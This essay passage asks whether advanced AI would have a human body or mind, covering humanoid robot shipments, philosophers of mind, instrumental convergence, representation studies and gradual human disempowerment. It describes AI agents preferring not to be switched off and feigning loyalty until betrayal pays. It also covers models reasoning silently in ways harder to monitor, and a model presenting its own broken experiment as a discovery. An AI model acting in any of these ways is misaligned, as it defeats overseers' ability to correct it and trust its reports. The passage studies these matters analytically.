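Shipments of humanoid robots have grown quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that just over 13,000 were shipped worldwide in 2025. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026 alone, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Its later count for the third quarter, reported in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, brought the year's total above 38,000. These numbers are uncertain, partly because firms count differently. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid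 Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives one estimate of 19,100 worldwide and another of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone.

How buyers use the robots matters more here than how many they buy. By Counterpoint's figures, over 60% of those shipped in the first half of the year went into entertainment, research or collecting training data. Another 19% served or guided visitors. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, about 4,000 robots in total. Factories install more than half a million ordinary industrial robots a year, and hardly any of those look human. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports a different breakdown for the estimate of 19,100, with more than 70% going to industrial and commercial users, though "commercial" may well include robots that entertain customers.

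A human shape is useful for a robot that dances on a stage or greets shoppers because people enjoy looking at it, but that isn't evidence that the shape is good for getting things done. Factories and warehouses provide a stronger test, which has only begun. The logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Meanwhile, Galbot, one of the five largest makers in Counterpoint's ranking, launched a two-armed robot on wheels in January for heavy industrial loads, much as Brooks had predicted.

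### Surroundings built for people

The argument from stairs and door handles is sound as long as most workplaces have them. But people built those workplaces to suit human bodies, and they can build new ones to suit machines. This has started in a small way. Brooks describes how makers of soft packaging and makers of suction grippers have adapted to each other, so that suction is now the easiest way to pick up many of the parcels delivered to homes. A warehouse designed for machines from the start might have no lights and no aisles wide enough for a person.

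The change could take a long time. Many houses last for more than a century, and it is usually cheaper to buy a robot that climbs stairs than to remove the stairs. As long as people live in those houses, some machines will probably need to fit them. The advantage of human training data may disappear sooner, because robots that have done a job millions of times will have their own records of it, possibly including touch. Neither advantage would justify keeping a human shape for machines in a mine, on an asteroid or in a city where nobody lives.

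### Agents without a fixed body

Humanoid robots also aren't the most agentic machines we have. The most capable AI agents now act through software. The agents that rewrote the classification of finite simple groups for Axiom, for example, worked entirely on computer files. An agent like that could also send emails, place orders and, if somebody connected it to a crane, operate the crane.

Brooks recalls that Alan Turing once thought the surest way to make an intelligent machine was to replace the parts of a man with machinery one by one, though Turing judged this too difficult for the technology of 1948. Engineers have since built very capable systems without reproducing the human body. Whether those systems reason in human-like ways is a separate question.

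Software agents still depend on chips in data centres, which use electricity and break down, and people do most of the repairs. If AIs ever became independent of humans, they would need machines to do that work. Some of these machines might be humanoid at first, since data centres have doors and corridors built for people. But the AIs directing them wouldn't have to stay in any one machine. HumanoidMegaHub reports that Amazon has built a single AI model for controlling robots and already runs it on 500 of them. If one program can control hundreds of bodies and move to new ones, asking which body it has is misleading.

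### Would old civilisations be machines?

Some astronomers and philosophers think alien civilisations have already gone through this kind of change. *Transhumanism in a cosmic perspective* (Larrey and Puleio, 2022) sets out the three premises on which the historian of astronomy Steven Dick bases this conclusion.

1. The oldest extraterrestrial intelligences could be several billion years old.
2. Technological civilisations last more than 100 years, and probably much longer.
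3. Over long periods, cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution and produces something far beyond biological intelligence.

If there is intelligent life beyond Earth, most of it is probably no longer biological. The philosopher Susan Schneider agrees that the greatest intelligences may be synthetic. She thinks the change from biological to machine intelligence might take only a few hundred years once a civilisation has the technology and wants to use it.

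The argument depends on how long civilisations last. Suppose a typical civilisation stops being biological after 300 years and survives for a million. If we came across one at a random moment in its history, there would be only a 0.03% chance that it was still biological. But if most civilisations destroy themselves within 200 years, most will still be biological when they end. Dick's minimum lifetime of 100 years is therefore too short to support his conclusion, which depends on his claim that civilisations last "probably much longer".

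The third premise is the least certain. Dick says that we know little about how cultural evolution works or where it leads, even on Earth. A civilisation might ban thinking machines, keep them as tools, or find that minds like its own can't run on them. Schneider allows for some of this by making the change depend on favourable cultural conditions. It's also possible that only a minority of civilisations make the change, but that their machines spread so widely that most intelligence is machine-based.

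Nobody has observed an alien civilisation, so Dick and Schneider have to start from what seems to be happening to us. Their argument already assumes that machines are likely to succeed humanity, so it can't serve as independent evidence that they will. It also concerns substrate, and a machine can have any shape. A civilisation of machines might keep the outline of its biological ancestors out of habit or affection. After a billion years, though, it would probably have replaced the staircases and other structures those ancestors built to suit their bodies.

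## Would a human-like mind be expected?

Machines might all have to think much as we do, even if they had very different bodies or no particular body. If so, the most agentic intelligence would be human-like in mental organisation even if its body were nothing like a person's. Some philosophers have defended this conclusion by asking what it takes to be a thinker at all. They argue, without any evidence about aliens or computers, that anything that meets the conditions must share our basic way of thinking.

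### Kant and Davidson on what every thinker must share

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant asked what makes experience possible. If a woman hears a door slam and then a dog bark, she has to hold both sounds in a single consciousness and put them in order to experience them as two events in one world. To judge that the slam startled the dog, she also needs the concept of a cause. Kant concluded that any mind that learns about objects by applying concepts to what it senses must be unified in this way and must use a few basic concepts, such as cause and substance. He also thought that people can only sense things in space and time, but that we can't tell whether other thinking beings have to do the same.

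In *Panoramas of Mind and Meaning* (2016), the American philosopher Robert Brandom takes Kant's main lesson to be that judging and acting differ from mere reactions because thinkers are responsible for them. If an engineer judges that a bridge is safe, her colleagues can ask why, and if she learns that its cables have rusted through, she ought to change her mind. On this reading, keeping its commitments consistent with one another makes a mind a single mind. Daryl Wennemann applies a similar idea to our successors in *Posthuman Personhood* (2013). As Roden summarises it, Wennemann thinks that true agents are persons who can answer to reasons and belong to a moral community. Posthumans would then be social beings, and arguably language users, however odd their bodies or habits.

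The philosopher Donald Davidson asked how we could tell that something has thoughts. Suppose an interpreter is among people whose language she doesn't know, and she notices that they make a certain sound when it rains. To translate the sound as "it's raining", she has to assume that they notice the rain and usually say what they believe. Davidson called this assumption the principle of charity. If she assumed they were wrong about nearly everything, she couldn't work out what any of their words meant. He concluded that we can recognise thought only where we can largely interpret it, and that interpreting a mind means finding it mostly right and mostly consistent by our own standards. If he is right, we would never have grounds for saying that something completely alien to us has a mind.

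He also had an argument about belief, which Roden sets out roughly as follows.

1. To believe something, a creature must understand that it could be mistaken.
2. To understand this, it must grasp that others can have true or false beliefs about the same thing.
3. It can compare its beliefs with theirs only in a shared language.
4. So only language users have beliefs.

The first step is hard to accept because a dog that barks up the wrong tree seems to have a false belief about where the cat is, although it has presumably never thought about error. Davidson denied that the dog has beliefs in the full sense. Even if he was right, that would not settle which creatures are agents. The mouse that learns to look for cheese on the other side passes the adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues without language.

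Davidson's point about interpretation has a different weakness, because things can exist without our being able to recognise them. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a world in which nobody's mind ever develops beyond that of a nine-year-old. These people could never understand general relativity, and one of them might argue that it made no sense to speak of truths they could never grasp. That person would be wrong, and Nagel thought we might be in the same position relative to some other kind of mind. Davidson's argument is therefore stronger as a warning about evidence, since we might mistake the behaviour of a very different posthuman mind for noise.

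### Reason as a social practice

Brandom's own theory requires less likeness to humans than it may seem to. He compares a person who says "that's red" with a parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things. Both react to the right objects, but the person has also made a claim. It commits her to the thing being coloured and not green, and her listeners can challenge her or rely on what she said. For Brandom, having reason means taking part in this game of giving and asking for reasons, in which each player keeps track of the others' commitments.

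In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), the philosopher Reza Negarestani argues that a mind doesn't require neurons. He thinks that a mind is defined by what it does, that it can do this only in a community with a language, and that a suitably built and educated machine could join such a community. Its members could then revise everything else about themselves, including their idea of what a human is. If he is right, the most agentic intelligence would resemble us in being able to justify what it says and does, but perhaps in little else.

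Language models show how little a participant in Brandom's game might need to resemble a human. They give reasons fluently and often withdraw a claim when someone points out an error. But a commitment is worth something only if others can hold the speaker to it later, and a copy of the model in one conversation may have no record of a promise that another copy made elsewhere. Engineers could fix this by giving all the copies a shared record of their promises, as a firm keeps its contracts on file. A thousand copies with one record might then qualify as a single participant, although no human mind is spread across copies in this way.

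### Roden's reply

Roden rejects even this limited requirement. In *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, he uses "bounded posthumanism" for views that posthuman agents would have to meet standards drawn from human reason or personhood. His alternative, developed in *Posthuman Life* (2014), is the disconnection thesis, which defines a posthuman as something that technical change has made able to live outside the human system, or a descendant of something that left in this way. The definition doesn't mention language, selves or reasons.

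Roden requires a posthuman to be an agent, because otherwise every discarded phone would count as posthuman. But by "agent" he means only something with "functional autonomy", the capacity to keep itself going by using its surroundings. He says that arthritis reduces a person's functional autonomy and that learning a skill increases it. Even a bacterium has some by this standard, so Roden's minimal agent may fall well short of the most agentic intelligence. Still, his account shows that something could become independent of us without first becoming a person.

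People think partly in sentences, such as "Lima is in Peru", but Roden suggests that if brains could share rich patterns of activity directly, their owners might stop needing sentences and eventually lose the ability to use them. He also draws on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who argued that our sense of being a single self depends on having all our senses and muscles in one body. If so, a swarm of separate machines might have experiences that belonged to no one in particular.

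Kantians might reply that experience without a subject is impossible. Roden doubts that anyone can know this by examining their own experience, because he thinks some of it is "dark", meaning that having it gives us little understanding of it. For example, we can see a difference between two very similar shades of red side by side, but can't remember them well enough to say later which one we saw. Our experience of time also seems to flow without gaps, but our attention and memory aren't good enough to examine it in the ever finer detail needed to check. If we don't fully know the structure of our own experience, we aren't in a good position to say that every possible mind must share it. This is a strong objection to anyone who relies on introspection, but a weaker one to Kant's argument about judgement, which concerns what a thinker has to be able to do.

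Roden objects that Brandom's theory explains one thinker by bringing in another. Brandom needs to say when a pattern of behaviour counts as a practice with rules, so that some moves are mistakes and not merely unusual. Roden argues that the best answer is that it counts if a competent interpreter would judge that it does. But the theory then depends on the interpreter's competence, which it hasn't explained. In *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, Roden traces the same problem back to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, whose work Brandom builds on.

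*Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020), a blog post about this criticism, suggests that Brandom's later work on Hegel may contain an answer. There, Brandom compares a community of thinkers to judges in a common-law system. Each judge interprets earlier rulings, and later judges decide whether the interpretation was sound, so nobody has to judge from outside the practice. The comparison helps, but it doesn't explain who counts as a judge. A community of machines might have something like courts and precedents that no human interpreter would recognise, and Brandom's theory gives no obvious way to tell whether the machines were reasoning.

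### The hyperplastic agent

Roden's most extreme example is an agent he calls "hyperplastic", which can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of itself without losing its agency or its ability to make further changes. *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability* describes such an agent with unpleasant memories of the taste of milk. A person might need hours of therapy to get over them, but this agent would find the connections responsible and change them.

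He argues that nobody could understand such an agent in terms of beliefs and desires, and he takes his main premise from Davidson.

1. Every mental event is also a physical event, but no strict laws connect physical descriptions with mental ones.
2. So when a hyperplastic agent plans a physical change to itself, it can't reliably infer what it will believe or want afterwards.
3. Rough rules learned from past changes won't help, because they hold only while the agent's basic structure stays much the same.
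4. So the agent can't use talk of beliefs and desires to predict itself or others like it, and neither can we.

People rely on such predictions all the time. A man who believes that the shop closes at six can assume that he will go on believing it until he learns otherwise. The hyperplastic agent can't assume this, because some unrelated change might delete the belief. Roden concludes that it would have to understand itself in quite different terms, and that we could not interpret it without giving up the framework we use for one another. This uses one part of Davidson's philosophy against another, because Davidson thought that anything with a mind must be interpretable.

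The second step is too strong, because predictions can be reliable without strict laws. Anaesthetists have no strict law linking chemistry to consciousness, but they can predict that a patient will be unconscious in a minute. A hyperplastic agent could also copy itself, change the copy and watch what it did. If the copy behaved well in a million trials, the agent would have good evidence about the effects of that change, though perhaps not about the effects of a thousand more changes.

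Roden supposes that the agent would have an "Agenda", a list of goals that its changes to itself must achieve, including staying alive and hyperplastic. He argues that it couldn't write the Agenda in terms of beliefs or values, since it couldn't tell which changes would preserve them. It could use only states that it could reliably infer from its physical make-up.

That restriction may not matter much for some goals. Suppose the agent wants as many steel spheres as possible. It can test a proposed change by counting how many spheres an altered copy makes, without describing the copy's psychology. If it accepts only changes that maintain sphere production, we can predict much of its behavior by assuming that it wants spheres, which is all that Dennett's intentional stance requires. A goal such as "be a good friend" would be harder to protect, because there is no simple way to measure friendship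 and an altered copy might have a different idea of what it is.

An agent that wants to keep its goals also has a reason to leave part of itself alone, even if it can change everything. If it rewrote its goals as readily as its memories, it would soon abandon whatever it had been pursuing and would no longer be very agentic. The most agentic intelligence would therefore probably be less hyperplastic in practice than Roden's limiting case, and somewhat easier to interpret.

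Roden has stated this conclusion more cautiously elsewhere. In "The Disconnection Thesis", he denied that posthumans would be uninterpretable in principle, since humans have no fixed essence that permanently limits what they can understand. The technology that made posthumans might also make go-betweens who could think in both human and posthuman formats. In 2018 he called hyperplasticity an ideal limit that might not be possible in a world like ours. The example of a hyperplastic agent still shows that we can describe a capable agent with almost none of our mental organisation, so anyone who thinks every agent must share that organisation needs to explain what is wrong with the description.

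### Familiar strategies and unfamiliar values

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a machine could be brilliant at physics and care only about steel spheres. "More or less" allows for exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for a simple mind to represent, or the goal of being stupid, which an intelligent agent wouldn't keep for long.

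Kantians are likely to object that reason itself gives every rational agent moral duties, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that filling the world with spheres was wrong and stop. The usual reply is that the machine could know what people mean by "wrong" and not care. If the Kantians are right, intelligent minds would converge on the moral truth, but their values might not be human-like, since people often disagree about morality and often ignore it.

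Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same means. He built on a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose ideas about self-improving machines also inspired Roden's hyperplastic agent. Whatever an agent wants, it can usually get more of it by staying in operation, keeping its present goals, becoming more capable and acquiring resources.

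A small example shows why. Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or carry on, which lets it reach any one of *k* others. If we know nothing about its goal, each of the *k* + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite. The chance that it prefers to carry on is

k / (k + 1)

which is 90% if there are nine other outcomes and 99% if there are ninety-nine. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They showed that in many environments the best strategy for most possible goals is to keep options open.

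But engineers don't pick an AI's goals at random. They could try to train a system to accept being switched off, or give it a short task for which a lot of money would be no use. The argument is strongest for agents with large, open-ended goals, which are also the agents most likely to have a lasting influence.

Together, the two theses predict that capable agents will resemble people in strategy but not necessarily in values. A charity and a drug cartel both need money, reliable staff and some privacy, though their aims differ greatly. An AI that cared only about spheres might likewise save resources, make alliances and keep its promises as long as doing so served its goal. Its partners could easily mistake this for loyalty and discover the difference only when breaking a promise served that goal better.

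Simple agents have developed some of these strategies in experiments without any human examples. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI had simulated agents play hide-and-seek hundreds of millions of times. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, which a child would also have thought of, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. The seekers also learned to ride on top of a moving box, a trick that a child probably wouldn't have thought of and that worked only because of a quirk in the simulated physics.

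### Whether AI systems converge on the same concepts

Both theses are about what agents want and do. An agent with strange values might still divide the world into the same kinds of things as we do, because it lives in the same world. In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues at MIT proposed a similar idea in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that the internal representations of AI models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the models become more capable. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this hypothesis, images and text are like different shadows of the same world, and models trained on either will come to represent that world in similar ways.

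A representation here is a list of numbers that a model produces for a picture or a piece of text. Two models may use quite different numbers, so the MIT researchers compared which items each model places close together. They took about a thousand pictures with captions, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and found each item's ten nearest neighbours in both. The alignment score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

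m = (1/n) Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

where n is the number of items, k is the number of neighbours, and A(i) and B(i) are the sets of neighbours of item i in the two models. If a picture of a canoe has four of its ten neighbours in common with its caption, it contributes 0.4. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance.

Better language models matched vision models more closely, including some vision models trained only on pictures. The best scores were around 0.16, far above chance but far below the maximum of 1. The researchers couldn't say whether the gap was mostly noise or a real difference between the models.

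*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) gave strong support to a narrower version of the idea. Rishi Jha and colleagues took pairs of models that turn text into lists of numbers and learned to translate one model's lists into the other's without any examples of the same text in both. They could do this only because the two sets of lists had much the same shape. For some pairs, they correctly matched more than 8,000 shuffled items. But all the models had learned from text that people wrote, so we can't infer from this result what a model would learn without it.

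Two studies in 2026 limited the original claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that larger networks score higher on common similarity measures simply because of their size. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores for shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but different models still agreed significantly about which items are neighbours.

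In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Sophia Koepke and colleagues repeated the neighbour test with millions of items instead of about a thousand, and agreement fell substantially. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a beagle may be the only other dog, and both models will find it. In a huge one, the models mostly disagree about which of many thousands of beagles is most similar. They still agreed about broad categories. The researchers also found that newer and stronger language models no longer matched vision models better than their predecessors did.

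Different models do seem to group dogs with other dogs. This is some evidence that models converge, but not that they converge on a human mind in particular. Even vision models learn from photographs that people took of things that interested them, usually with the subject near the middle of the frame, so the convergence may come from human choices in the training data.

Networks can also learn things from those photographs that people can't see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs slightly so that a network would misclassify them, for example taking a dog for a cat. They then gave each picture the wrong label and trained a new network on these pictures. To a person, the training set was full of dogs labelled as cats, but the new network did far better than chance on ordinary pictures. It had learned from faint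 patterns that people don't notice but that do help to distinguish cats from dogs. People and networks can therefore agree on what is in a picture for different reasons.

### What models inherit from human text

Language models offer the clearest examples of human-like concepts in machines. In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Changde Du and colleagues showed models three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out, collecting 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects. From these answers they identified 66 dimensions the models used to compare objects. Most of the dimensions made sense to people, and the resulting map of objects was much like one based on human answers.

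These models learn by predicting human writing, which explains much of this. Keeping track of who knows about the knife and who is lying helps a model predict what a character in a detective story will say. Having something like a concept of an insult helps it predict the next line of a quarrel. The writers had human concepts, so a model that predicts their writing well will probably acquire similar ones, or at least others that serve the same purpose.

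The same training explains why models have human-like personas. Human text contains many speakers, and a model learns to continue the words of any of them. Engineers then train it further to speak consistently as one character, usually a helpful assistant. When the assistant apologises or makes a joke, it does what people in its position do in the text. A model may even write that it is tired, although it has no muscles and doesn't need sleep. It evidently inherited that phrase from human text, since an agent can be intelligent without getting tired.

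Concepts such as number and cause are harder to judge. A model could have inherited them from us, but any agent that acts in our world might also need them. Language models would learn these concepts from human text either way, so the fact that models have them can't show that intelligence requires them.

The influence of human text may also weaken. Developers now train models partly by trial and reward, and partly on text that other models wrote. Human text is still the foundation, but a system that learned mostly from its own successes would be less likely to keep human habits that didn't help it succeed.

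### How current AI differs from human minds

Until recently, models solved difficult problems by writing out their reasoning in ordinary language. They now depend on this less, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the change as part of a wider decline in how easily people can oversee AI systems. The institute tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out any steps. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models tested could only solve problems that would take the student about six minutes.

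People can also think without writing, so silent reasoning isn't alien in itself. But a student who worked on a problem for 40 minutes without paper would still go through a long series of steps, and could usually describe some of them afterwards. We know much less about what the model does between reading the problem and answering. The finding doesn't show what this hidden process is like, but it removes a reason for thinking that models reason as we do, since the written steps that looked so human now seem to be optional for many problems.

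*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), an OpenAI study, helps to explain the trend. It reports that models get better at reasoning without written steps as they get better at predicting text in their initial training, and with some changes to their design. A model that gets better at predicting human writing can therefore have less need to reason in human words. Its writing can become more human-like while the process behind it becomes harder to compare with ours.

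Their abilities are also distributed differently from ours. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in which players have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. When Epoch AI gave the same model ordinary work from its own office, the model met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its staff, as did Claude Fable 5.1 (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. A person who could solve research-level mathematics would probably have noticed the mistake.

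When asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples to follow but included so much information that the result was hard to read. Hong and colleagues found that the models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

Newer models were still uneven in November. Even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, were among the six that fell short of Epoch's staff standard in Hong's tests. Their index scores are about the same, but they were 17 points apart on the office work. People who are good at one kind of mental work are usually good at others, so two job candidates with equal test results wouldn't normally differ so much at work. The models also tended to settle for their first attempt and to prefer their own output to better human work,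 faults that are also common in people.

Some of this unevenness may be temporary. Epoch has already dropped basic chart-making from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time. Developers also concentrate on skills that a computer can mark, so the gaps may reflect their priorities more than the nature of machine minds. But a child can learn without a marking scheme that an empty answer may mean a broken experiment. For now, these systems seem to share many of our concepts but combine and use them in ways that no person does.

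### Separating inheritance from convergence

Researchers could find out which human traits intelligence requires by training capable agents without human data such as text, photographs or recordings. Several groups of agents with different bodies and learning methods would learn in a simulated world with physical laws, scarce resources and other agents. Researchers would then check whether the agents had developed concepts such as object and cause, a single self with continuous memories, and values such as fairness.

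They would compare the results with those for similar networks trained on human text, and with untrained networks, to see how much of the apparent likeness comes from the measuring method. Traits that appeared in every group without human data would probably be products of convergence, while those that appeared only after training on human text would look inherited. Some traits might depend on circumstances. If agents became loyal only in worlds where they met the same partners repeatedly, we could expect loyalty in only some successors.

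Chess programs provide a small version of this experiment. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing only against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that its network represented many things that human players care about, such as king safety. Since AlphaZero had no human games to learn from, this is real evidence of convergence.

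AlphaZero's knowledge overlapped with ours but also went beyond it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the same network for ideas missing from human play. They turned some of these ideas into practice positions for four leading grandmasters. The grandmasters got better at solving positions of the same kind, so people could learn part of what was new.

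People invented chess's fixed rules and single aim, so AlphaZero had little room to develop different values or a different kind of self. A richer simulation would leave more room, but nobody has yet trained a broadly capable agent without human data. The simulation's designers would probably fill it with familiar things, such as solid objects and rival individuals, and so encourage familiar minds. To test whether a human-like mind should be expected, they would have to vary the world as much as the agents.

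An easier test would be to remove one trait from the human data. Engineers might, for example, delete every passage about grudges, train agents on the rest, and let them trade with one another for a long time. If the agents began to refuse profitable deals with partners who had once cheated them, grudges would probably be a common solution to the problem of dealing with cheats. Removing every trace of grudges would be hard, because people who bear them write differently even about other subjects.

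Davidson's problem would return when the researchers interpreted the results. McGrath's team could find king safety in AlphaZero because they knew to look for it. A concept with no human counterpart is much harder to find, so a search that starts from a list of human concepts will tend to make any mind look more like ours than it is. Schut's team partly avoided this by starting from AlphaZero's best moves and asking what explained them. Researchers studying a more general agent could do the same with its most successful plans, though they might not always understand why the plans worked.

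## How humanity could fade without a catastrophe

If the most agentic intelligence doesn't need a human body or a human mind, people could lose their place in the world without a war or plague. Dan Faggella expects this to happen soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes him as saying "humanity would be attenuated. So we would fade out." Faggella doubts people will have much control over this, but he hopes they can arrange "a nice way of bowing out".

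Attenuation is a gradual decline in humanity's numbers, influence or distinctive traits, without a single catastrophe. Unlike extinction, it can stop at any point and leave people alive. Disempowerment, the loss of control over the future, counts as attenuation only if it happens gradually, and a population can shrink or change without losing control. Enhancement adds abilities, such as a sharper memory, so it isn't a decline in itself, but it can also take away a distinctive trait. For example, if everyone took a drug that made grief impossible, some people would call it progress and others a loss.

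People could become more numerous while losing influence and changing in character. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that Elon Musk has said people will be "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence exists. Labradors are numerous and mostly well fed, but they decide almost nothing, and breeders have made them much tamer than wolves.

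### Decline in numbers

Where few children die, a population stays steady if women have about 2.1 children each on average. If they have 1.5, each generation is 1.5/2.1, or about 71%, as large as the last. After *n* generations, eight billion people become

N(n) = 8 billion × (1.5/2.1)ⁿ

which is about 280 million after ten generations, or roughly three centuries, and under 10 million after twenty. Everyone in this example could live a long and comfortable life.

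Birth rates probably wouldn't stay the same for that long, though. Suppose 1% of people belong to communities where women have three children each, and the children grow up to do the same. After ten generations, those communities would have about 2.8 billion members. The Amish in the United States already have much larger families than their neighbours, and most of their children stay in the community. A low average birth rate may therefore do more to change who is alive than to end humanity. It would be more dangerous if its cause affected every community. AI companions might have that effect if people everywhere came to prefer them to human partners.

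### Decline in influence

Influence is harder to measure than population. Suppose we could add up all the effective action in the world, meaning the decisions and work that actually change what happens, and that AI's share starts at 1%. The ratio of AI's share to the human share is then 1 to 99. If this ratio doubles every year, AI's share after *t* years is

s(t) = 2ᵗ / (2ᵗ + 99)

Without anyone having to die, AI's share reaches about 7% after three years, passes half in under seven, and rises to 91% after ten and 99% after about thirteen.

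The 1% start and the yearly doubling are assumptions, and nobody has measured either. If the ratio doubled only every five years, AI would take 33 years to reach half. The doubling could also stop, for example if people reserved enough jobs for themselves by law.

People might not do any less than before. If human action stays constant, AI's share of all action reaches 99% when the total is about a hundred times its starting size. Anyone who looked only at what people were doing would see no decline. The early years would also look harmless, since people would still do more than 90% of everything after three years.

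### How institutions could stop needing people

A smaller share of influence would matter less if companies and governments kept serving people anyway, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that they might not. People deliberately steer institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human work to run, so they have to treat people reasonably well. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that we overlook it because nobody has seen an economy or a state without it.

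In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A nurse can buy coffee because a hospital pays her, and farmers and shippers supply it because she can pay them. If AI did her job and nearly everyone else's, most people would lose the income that gives others a reason to supply them. No company would have to intend this. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and students would stop training for jobs they expected machines to take.

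Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. A police officer can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who mistreats the whole population may soon run short of money and police. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-powered state to today's "rentier states", whose governments get most of their income from oil and have less need to answer to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police would need its citizens even less. Elections might continue, but politicians could come to rely on AI even to interpret existing laws.

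Culture has had a similar safeguard. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AIs could also spread beliefs, a destructive belief could survive without living believers.

These changes would make one another harder to resist. For example, voters could ask the state to share out AI profits. That would replace lost wages, but people would then depend on the state for income while the state no longer depended on their taxes.

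The result could be comfortable or fatal. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich, and perhaps grow richer, but control a shrinking share of the economy. They compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which now produce more elaborate art and reach more people than before but have little influence on the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford what they need to live.

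This argument requires fewer assumptions about AI than Sutton's or Hendrycks's, since no machine has to be selfish or seek power. But it does require AI to keep improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. That assumption is reasonable for the next few years, given how quickly AI has improved, but it would fail if governments agreed on a limit.

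The comparison with oil states suggests only that a government that doesn't need its citizens can neglect them more easily, and it won't necessarily do so. Norway has enormous oil income and remains a democracy, probably in part because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Kulveit and colleagues suggest strengthening institutions now and giving people AI delegates that would argue for their interests at machine speed. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

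### The dispute of November 2026

People could also give up control on purpose. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026 that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would increasingly run companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball thought people in the industry accepted this "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", rather than because they agreed it was good. Ball urged the audience to reject it. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay based on the lecture, notes that the views are Ball's own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

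On November 25, Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once the evidence shows that the cars are safer than human drivers. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

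An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Rival executives had already criticised the idea of a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

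Amodei replied the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, where a ruler's efficiency doesn't justify taking away people's right to govern themselves. He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

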